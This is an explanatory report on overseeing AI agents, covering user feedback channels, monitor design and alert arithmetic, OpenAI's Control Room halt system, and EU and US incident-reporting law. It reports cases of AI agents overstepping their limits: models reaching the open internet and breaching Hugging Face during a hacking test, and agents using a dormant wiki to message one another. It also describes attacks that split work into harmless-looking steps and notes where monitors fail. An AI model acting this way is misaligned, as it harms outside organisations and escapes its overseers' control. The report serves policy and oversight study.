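Thumbs ratings also measure user satisfaction, not whether the system behaved well. The employees who bought metal cubes below cost from Claude's vending machine would have had every reason to click thumbs up. So might a user who is growing too attached to a companion chatbot. A company can learn from ratings about errors that annoy users, but not about harm to people affected by a system they don't use. An employer that screens applicants with AI could, at little cost, link to the same short form in its rejection emails.

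Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the national authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision. The article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. In some countries it wasn't clear where to send a complaint. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, several member states had yet to appoint their authorities in the summer of 2026, and only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had given the Commission a single point of contact. These private complaints may also be less effective than public ones, if the Chinese experience with public appeals over factory emissions is any guide.

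Specialists who find flaws can get much more attention, at least when the company has invited them. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic strengthened the screening model, and Apollo then tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened model caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

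| Channel | Who reads the report | How fast | Does the person get an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's thumbs down | The product owner or a delegate | "Regularly" | Not promised |
| Oregon's escalation for higher-risk uses | A human reviewer | No deadline yet | Yes |
| Request for an explanation, Article 86 | The operator | No deadline in the article | Yes, the explanation |
| Complaint to a national authority, Article 85 | The authority, where one exists | No deadline in the article | Not promised |
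| Apollo's attacks on auto mode | Anthropic's engineers | Within a two-week project | Yes, a fix and a second test |

The person with the most at stake, such as the rejected applicant, gets the slowest and least certain response. This is partly because Anthropic was paying Apollo and had a product to launch. But Apollo's report was also easier to act on because it contained attacks that engineers could run again, whereas a thumbs down with no description gives the product owner almost nothing to investigate. A feedback button could make such complaints easier to investigate by attaching the conversation's reference number, so that staff can find the matching log entries. Users should know that it does this, since it also lets staff read what they wrote.

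### Choices for a designer

What people can do with a notice depends on when they receive it. An applicant who learns about the scoring software before applying can ask for a human reader or write out the name of the licence in full, but one who learns about it in the rejection email can only complain. Users can most easily correct an agent's misunderstanding when it presents its plan, before there is any work to undo, though a question about an attachment has to wait until the agent has chosen one.

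Deciding how often to interrupt users is harder, because each extra request makes the others less likely to be read. One workable rule is to ask only about actions the user can't reverse, such as sending an external email, and to let the agent edit files freely as long as it keeps the old versions. Designers could also routinely check whether people still read the requests by using Anthropic's method of inserting a dangerous request that cannot run. If staff missed these test requests, a firm could reduce the total number of requests until they began to catch them. Staff would have to know that such tests happen, and if a manager used the results to punish individuals, people would soon refuse everything.

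The amount of detail depends on what the reader has to decide. For the email agent, a useful request would be "Send the signed contract to a press address that this firm has never written to?" The exact command, the file's hash and the grant number belong in the log or behind a link. Describing the recipient this plainly might have stopped tx-23.

The reader also needs a way to respond. The agent's user needs a button that stops the whole task, next to the one that refuses a single action, and a text field for explaining a refusal, so that the agent doesn't simply look for another way to do the same thing. The applicant needs the name of a person at the company, a date by which that person will reply, and a reference number that matches the log entry.

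## Alerting operators in time to act

A user usually watches one agent at a time, but an operator may run hundreds, far more than its staff could follow. Operators therefore rely on monitors to alert a person when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) calls this real-time failure detection, which it defines as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's actions as they happen, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person.

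Whether to halt the agent or call someone depends on how much judgement the case needs. In the vending machine shop, software can compare each price with the item's cost and block the sale without asking anyone. If a sales agent seems to exaggerate what a product can do, a person has to read the conversation. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80.2% rated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, a governance company with an interest in that result.

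Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. OpenAI estimates that its own system adds less, about 20% on top of the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Either cost gives an operator a reason to monitor some agents more closely than others.

### How much monitoring an agent needs

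Partnership on AI names three factors that raise the need for live checks. The first is high stakes, meaning that a failure could be serious, as with an agent that handles financial data or can alter critical code. Stakes are low for an agent that summarises documents. The second is low reversibility, meaning that a failure is hard to correct afterwards. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a closed test environment counts as reversible. The third is broad affordances, meaning that the agent's design enables it to do more. An agent that picks its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and plans far ahead can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed workflow.

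For four systems, the factors might come out like this:

| System | Stakes | Reversibility | What it is able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | Low | High: staff can correct the text | Little: reads and writes text |
| Vending machine shop | Low: small sums | Low once an item has left the machine | A lot: sets prices and orders stock |
| Email agent | High: confidential documents | None: nobody can recall a delivered email | Little: reads one folder and sends mail |
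| CV-scoring software | High: a regulated use | High until someone else has the job | Little: produces a score |

Factors such as stakes and reversibility can conflict, and Partnership on AI's summary gives no formula for combining them. It lists scheduling as low-stakes work and sending messages as irreversible, so an agent that sends meeting invitations is doing work that is both low-stakes and irreversible. A workable approach is to use reversibility to decide whether a check must come before the action, and stakes to decide how many resources to devote to the check.

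Operators may also underestimate what an agent can do. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten practitioners and learned that company agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, said a colleague with no right to see patient records could reach them through an agent built by someone who had that right. An operator that judged this agent by its job description would monitor it too little.

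### Before an action, during it and across steps

No single check catches every failure, so Partnership on AI recommends layers of them. The email agent could have a check at each of three points:

- **Before the action.** The monitor holds each message until it has found a grant for that recipient and attachment.
- **During the action.** The agent is sending a notice to 2,000 clients, and the monitor stops it when the first 20 messages turn out to carry the wrong client's name.
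- **Across steps.** The monitor raises an alert because the agent opened a confidential folder and, ten minutes later, began writing to an address the firm has never used.

The check across steps is the hardest to build. Kaptein and colleagues describe it as a function with four inputs: which agent is acting, every step it has taken so far, the action it proposes next, and the state of the organisation around it. The function returns the probability that the action would break a policy. For an email to a new address, it might return 1% if the agent has read only public price lists and 40% if it has just opened a confidential deal file (illustrative figures). The operator sets the probability at which the software blocks the action or alerts someone.

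A list of permitted tools can't make this distinction, because it permits the same tools whatever the agent did beforehand. An instruction in the agent's prompt only makes a breach less likely. Kaptein and colleagues also want the check to run outside the agent, where code the agent writes can't bypass it. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments with it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, because the model had misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI's new monitor, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), reviews everything the model has done in a session for signs that it is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

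To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company gave no counts, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way on the second run. OpenAI had made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

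### The arithmetic of alerts

Interruptions become a serious problem at scale because harmful actions are rare. A monitor can be right about almost every action and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

1. It catches 0.9 × 100 = 90 harmful actions.
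2. It wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,900, or about 1,000 harmless ones.
3. Staff therefore receive about 1,090 alerts, of which roughly one in 12 is real.
4. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 91 hours to review, every day.

That is a full day's work for 13 people who each review alerts for seven hours. If the agents run around the clock, an alert arrives every 79 seconds on average, enough to keep nearly four reviewers constantly busy. With exactly four on duty, alerts that arrived close together would have to wait, and the agents could carry on in the meantime.

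The share of alerts that are correct depends on the fraction of actions that are harmful (p), the fraction of harmful actions the monitor catches (h), and the fraction of harmless actions it flags (f).

Share of alerts that are real = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

With p = 0.0001, h = 0.9 and f = 0.001, about 8% of alerts are real. An operator can raise this share by improving the monitor or by checking only a group of actions in which harm is more common. If only 10,000 of the daily actions are irreversible, such as payments and external emails, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful ones, p for this group is 0.008. The same monitor then raises about 82 alerts, of which 72 are real, and staff can review them in under seven hours. To reach the same share while checking every action, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only one harmless action in about 80,000, instead of one in 1,000.

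The narrower check misses more harmful actions, however. It skips the other 990,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, and fails to flag eight of the 80 harmful actions it does examine, so 28 go unflagged each day instead of ten. Staff could in theory reverse the 20 it skips, but only if they found out about them. For example, if an agent overwrote customers' addresses in a database that keeps the old versions, parcels would go to the wrong homes until somebody noticed. A monitor that examines only outgoing email also can't take account of what the agent did beforehand.

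A compromise is to check everything and have a slower, more careful program review the alerts before any person does. If that program dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the real ones, the figures would be as follows:

| | Check everything | Check irreversible actions only | Check everything, then review automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alerts reaching staff | 90 | 72 | 86 |
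| False alerts reaching staff | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Review time a day | 91 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| Harmful actions that staff never see | 10 | 28 | 14 |

The gains in the third column depend on the second program judging alerts accurately. If it shares the first monitor's weaknesses, it will dismiss real alerts along with the false ones. The second stage also takes time, so an operator would still want to hold irreversible actions until both stages had finished.

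OpenAI uses a version of this arrangement for its own agents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how it worked in October 2026. Lightweight classifiers scan the model's internal activity and flag possible concerns, though this produces some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. Training runs for the most advanced models and the company's internal coding agents skip the scan and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also describes a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

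OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the lightweight scan didn't flag. Operators can use this kind of sample to estimate how much their monitor misses, which they can't learn from the alerts alone. In the illustrative example, ten harmful actions escape the monitor every day. A 5% sample would contain one of them every two days on average, or about 15 a month, enough for a rough estimate of the total if the reviewers recognise them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

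Most operators could not copy the whole arrangement. A company that rents a model from a provider usually can't see the model's internal activity, so its monitors have to work from messages, tool calls and its own gateway records.

### Five seconds in financial markets

Financial regulators have dealt with fast automated systems for longer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor that trading in real time for signs of disorder, including their clients' trading through the firm. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. The companion rules for exchanges and other trading venues, on EUR-Lex, justify the limit on the grounds that an alert must come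 as close to instantly as technology allows to be effective.

The regulation also requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function to monitor it. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. Firms must periodically test their emergency contacts, including those for outside trading hours.

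Firms must also have what the European Commission calls "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue they are connected to. Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already gone through, so firms need other controls as well. The Commission calls for checks before an order leaves the firm, live alerts during trading, and controls afterwards on the risks the firm has taken on. Partnership on AI recommends similar layers for agents.

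The five-second limit would be hard to transfer to AI agents. A trading monitor compares numbers such as prices, volumes and limits, while a monitor for an office agent may have to read an hour of work and judge what it was leading to. The staffing rules would transfer more easily. An operator could name a person who can stop each agent, make sure that this person doesn't report to the manager whose sales depend on the agent, and call them on a weekend to check that they can be reached.

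### From an alert to a halt

Stopping a system takes time in three stages: from event to alert, from alert to decision, and from decision to halt. Companies have recently made the halt much faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's use of alignment training, closed environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring from research through public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of that post, OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

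OpenAI calls the system Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
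4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. The engine then refuses all further requests from it.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system caches permissions, storing recent answers briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request, so work stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

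OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research code varies from team to team and changes constantly, while every job must go through the engine to get output. However, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may keep running after the stop order, although it gets no more output from the model. So a file transfer that the agent had already started might still finish.

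The 35 seconds start only when a person or software gives the order. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Monitoring flagged the run within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, should make such delays less likely because it doesn't depend on each job to shut itself down.

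Deciding how to respond to an alert may now be the slowest step. Under a rule that Help Net Security reported in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September, the company also proposed a priority alert that would call an on-call person and pause the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

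| | To the alert | To a decision | To the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading | 5 seconds from the event | As soon as possible | Immediate, for unexecuted orders |
| OpenAI's research jobs | Target of 30 minutes after a concern surfaces | 30 minutes, then a pause unless the alarm is false | At most 35 seconds |

If every stage took the full time, an OpenAI job could run for just over an hour after a concern surfaced. An agent taking one action every ten seconds would complete about 360 in that hour. So a fast halt can't replace checks before irreversible actions, though it limits how far a failure spreads. Outsiders can't yet judge how well the process works, because OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many halts followed a false alert, as CIOL notes.

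An ordinary operator can halt a rented agent by revoking its passwords and permissions, or by closing its account at the mail gateway, but only if the operator knows the agent exists. Nearly all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed agreed that a company needs an inventory of its agents, with an owner for each. Some companies had thousands of agents, many of them built by staff without technical training. The interviewees feared that agents with no clear owner to switch them off could go on setting themselves new tasks.

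### The human overseer under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and the oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the operator. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

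As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

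For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift that requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

The words "safe state" matter because stopping halfway can cause harm. If an agent moving client files to a new server has deleted the first 500 originals before copying all the files, an immediate halt could leave the firm without a complete set on either server. A provider could make the agent copy and verify everything before it deletes anything, so that staff can safely stop it at any point.

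Unlike the trading rules, Article 14 sets no time limits, and it doesn't require the overseer to be independent of whoever profits from the system. A recruiter could therefore be responsible both for filling vacancies quickly and for questioning the software that speeds up hiring.

Automation bias can defeat oversight even when the overseer is competent and honest. Suppose the CV-scoring software gives a sound score 95% of the time. A recruiter who checks its first 50 scores will find most of them right and will reasonably begin to check less, including when a score is wrong. The bias also affects what people look for. If the software normally raises an alert when it can't read a CV, a recruiter may assume that a CV without an alert was read correctly.

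Overload makes this worse. In the illustrative example with 1,090 alerts a day, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right about 92% of the time. If the operator had three reviewers instead of 13, the reviewers would have about 70 seconds for each alert, and some would probably start dismissing alerts on sight. With the narrower check, dismissing every alert would be wrong 88% of the time, so the same reviewers would soon learn that the alerts deserve attention and might review them more carefully.

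Article 14 tries to counter the bias by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The survey of developers who use coding agents suggested that awareness may not be enough. Kaptein and colleagues give another reason not to rely on approval, which is that a reviewer judges the action on the screen, but the breach may already have happened in an earlier step. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of steps that each look harmless. They would have software evaluate the whole sequence first, then use human approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant context.

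An employer could apply this to hiring by asking recruiters to judge a small random share of CVs before they see the software's score, then comparing the score with these independent judgements. It could also record how often recruiters override the score. If they almost never do, the software may be excellent or the recruiters may have stopped reading the CVs. To find out which, the employer could occasionally insert an invented CV with an obviously wrong score and see whether anyone corrects it.

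## Reporting incidents to regulators

Authorities outside the company that runs an AI system usually learn of a failure only when somebody reports it, and until recently few laws required anyone to do so. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own reporting laws.

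### Who must report, and how soon

In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with Article 55. The American laws are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and amended in 2026. Both apply to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

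| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused | A serious incident involving the model | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A similar list |
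| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days by severity | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
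| What becomes public | Article 73 requires no publication | No incident reports, only summaries of some safety documents | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly reports by the office |
| In force | August 2026 on paper | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's part in it, so a company that monitors badly can take longer to report without missing a deadline. Under Article 73, the deadline can also run from when the operator becomes aware. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would pass the duty to report to the operator if the provider does not respond within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

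The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the reports contain, including a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective action.

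A company can't assemble all of that after an incident. The Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that the information is often scattered and some of it may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices an incident. A company that kept no log of what its agent read, for instance, could meet the five-day deadline and still have no root cause to report two months later.

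### Whether Article 73 binds anyone yet

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it binds practically nobody. Like the right to an explanation, it depends on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and those rules have been postponed. They are in Section 1 of the Act's Chapter III, and the Digital Omnibus of the European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it kept its original date.

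Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly after that date. So the provider of a CV-scoring tool on sale today has no duty under Article 73 to report a failure in early 2027. It would still have none in 2028 if the design had not changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the high-risk rules that lawmakers agreed to delay.

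A court could read these provisions differently, because nothing in them expressly postpones Article 73. Other laws still apply. If a screening agent sends applicants' files to strangers, the employer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation, whether or not the agent counts as high-risk.

Article 55 has no such gap. At the end of 2026 it is the main AI-specific reporting duty in force in the EU, but it covers few companies. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that five to 15 providers would fall under it.

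### Fast for a regulator, late for the person harmed

A two-day deadline is much shorter than an annual one, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes more than 17,000 actions in two days and about 130,000 in 15. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Those measures can therefore come up to nine days after the company becomes aware of a disrupted power grid, and up to 22 days after it becomes aware of most other incidents. A report on this schedule would come too late to stop the email that leaked an applicant's file.

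Reporting an incident can help prevent the next one. Hundreds of operators may run the same model, and an authority that hears of a fault at one of them can warn the others or order a correction. Reporting can also protect evidence. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Engineers may find this awkward, since their first instinct will be to fix the fault. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider can send a few lines at once and the analysis later.

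A reporting deadline is most useful to an authority when it is shorter than the time the fault would take to cause harm elsewhere. Two days might be enough for a biased scoring tool, whose harm builds up over months, but it is far too long for an agent that copies an attack from one company to the next. In that case, the provider has to halt the agent.

### Access to the records themselves

The AI Office doesn't have to wait for a report, because the Digital Omnibus gave it powers to investigate the systems it supervises. A company may decline a "simple request" for information, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the office asks by formal decision, the company can be fined for an incomplete answer as well as a false one. The office can also order a company to give it access to a system and explain it, and it can send inspectors to copy records and seal premises.

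Its power to order a company to retain data could be the most useful of these, because companies may delete some logs after only six months. Signatories of the Code keep incident records for at least five years. They must also keep an up-to-date description of each model, its evaluations and its safeguards, which the AI Office can request.

A regulator with a right of access to an AI system still has to work out how to use that right. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that in July 2026 the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic over how to test its Mythos model. The Commission wanted to avoid endangering essential infrastructure and to prevent the company from learning sensitive information from the tests.

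Some researchers would go further and let authorities watch AI systems continuously. Gardhouse and colleagues want authorities to monitor agents in use, and the automatic inspector that Marino and Lane outline could in principle report to an authority as well as to the company. Chinese environmental regulators already receive hourly readings from factories, but many violations continued and plants were often wrongly flagged. Data from AI agents would be harder to interpret than sulphur dioxide readings, and it would give the state people's correspondence.

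Staffing is the other constraint. When they finished the Code in July 2025, the experts who led work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time. An office this stretched would get little from a live feed. A more realistic design would give it routine access to a few counts, such as how often a company's monitors halted an agent and how often staff overrode the halt, and let it request the full log when a count jumped.

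### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into it while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI, Hugging Face, the AI Office and the public learned about it in stages:

- **26 May.** Models under test had reached the open internet by this date, and a team inside OpenAI noticed, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Around the same time the models began to find Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI thinks had no connection with the later breach.
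- **9 July.** The attack began during an OpenAI evaluation, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The public record in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives 11 July.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face told the public that an autonomous AI agent had carried out a significant breach of its systems.
- **21 July.** OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that it had not released.
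- **23 July.** The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had notified it, but gave no date for the notification.
- **24 July.** Neither company had yet disclosed exactly when the attack took place, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) pointed out.
- **29 July.** Hugging Face had by now published a detailed account, while OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI (2026) added that outside reviewers, including the evaluation group METR, were examining how the models had behaved.
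- **26 August.** OpenAI published its full report, which conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".
- **14 October.** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged what the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

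Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public, though the AI Act didn't require it to. If it had kept quiet, the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to disclose the incident. It is unclear whether OpenAI notified the AI Office before or after Hugging Face's disclosure, because the Commission hasn't published the date of the notification. Without that date and the date on which OpenAI realised its models were responsible, outsiders can't tell whether the company met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

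Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic, apparently prompted by the disclosure, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' live systems. A confidential report to the AI Office alone might not have led Anthropic to do this review.

### Why the next such incident may not be reportable

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. In the online journal Lawfare in July, Arnold and Llerena (2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*) treated it as evidence that companies can lawfully keep an incident in internal testing to themselves, and called for better rules on sharing information. In October, also in Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) concluded that the EU AI Act required this incident to be reported but might not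 cover future ones.

The Act could require a company to report one incident but not a very similar one. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's version of the amended Act, excludes research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the reporting duty in Article 55 is tied to market access. On that reading, an escape from a laboratory test creates no duty to report, regardless of the damage it causes.

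Three points weaken that reading for this case. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model operating inside another company's systems has arguably left the laboratory. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply when a model escapes a test environment and affects the EU market. And GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike the other model, had been released, so an exclusion for models not yet on the market fits it poorly.

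Without those facts, the duty may not apply. If the next incident involved only an unreleased model that broke into a company outside the EU, and nobody in the EU noticed any effect, OpenAI or any other provider could argue that the Act did not cover it. Yet the danger would be much the same, and possibly greater, since the newest model is usually the most capable.

The American laws would probably not have helped with the July breach. Most of the incidents SB 53 lists involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach physically hurt nobody. The law also lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a model that left a hacking test meets those conditions.

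SB 53 does cover internal use in another way. Every three months by default, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only in-house. They must do this even if no incident has occurred.

### Where to draw the line

Reporting laws leave out several kinds of event that critics would include. The simplest is the near miss, which the Code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. For example, a monitor might hold back an email with the wrong applicant's file. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses. The Code requires companies to consider them when reassessing their own risks, but only serious incidents go to the AI Office.

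Other incidents aren't clearly "serious". In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this to the Commission. Hennis doubts that it had to, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and damage to a neglected wiki is hardly serious damage to property. In September, however, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. Smaller companies without OpenAI's lawyers will hardly find it easier to tell which incidents they must report.

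Harm can also come from several systems interacting. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one incident. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. Each provider could check its own software and find nothing wrong.

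A provider must report once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. When two pricing systems from different providers together raise fuel prices, neither provider sees enough to establish that link, so neither reporting deadline starts. The Act counts harm that a system causes "indirectly", which could cover some of these cases. But higher fuel prices aren't on its list of serious harms anyway.

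The same article describes an attack in which hackers split their work into tasks that each looked harmless and had Claude carry them out. No single task would clearly have been reportable. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to cover cumulative harm and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report it.

### Fewer reports or more

The European Commission's draft guidance would count a breach of fundamental rights as a serious incident only if it interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A hiring tool that discriminates systematically would qualify, but one unfair rejection would not. The draft also tries to limit duplicate reports where several EU laws cover the same event, partly to prevent what A&O Shearman calls reporting fatigue.

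Too many reports can also overwhelm the officials who read them. For example, if ten providers each sent 30 near-miss reports a week and an official needed one working day to assess each report, the AI Office would need 60 people for that task alone. If each provider instead reported only serious incidents, at a rate of one a month, a staff of five could spend ten person-days on each report.

Reports also take a lot of work, because the company must keep updating each one until it has found the cause. They contain sensitive material too. An account of a near miss may describe a weakness that the company has not yet repaired, which an attacker who obtained the report could exploit. EU law requires the AI Office to keep the reports it receives confidential, but any office that collects them from every leading developer becomes an attractive target.

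The OpenAI case illustrates a drawback of a high threshold. OpenAI's team noticed models on the open internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but nobody had yet suffered a serious harm, so the "serious" threshold gave OpenAI no clear reason to tell anyone. A duty to report near misses might have alerted the AI Office in early June. This alone probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, since the office's enforcement powers began only in August and the company's own staff, who knew more, didn't stop the tests in time. But an early report would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what had happened and what the company planned to do about it.

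Near misses are also more frequent than disasters, so regulators can learn more from them. An authority that receives two reports a year can't tell whether the risk is rising. With 500, it could see whether the same kind of failure recurred at several companies, which no single company can see.

But a broad duty to report can give companies a reason to build monitors that catch less, because every event caught means another report to file. The Code tries to reduce companies' fear of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis thinks this provision explains why OpenAI could risk reporting the wiki. It is less reassuring to a company that expects a report to start an investigation.

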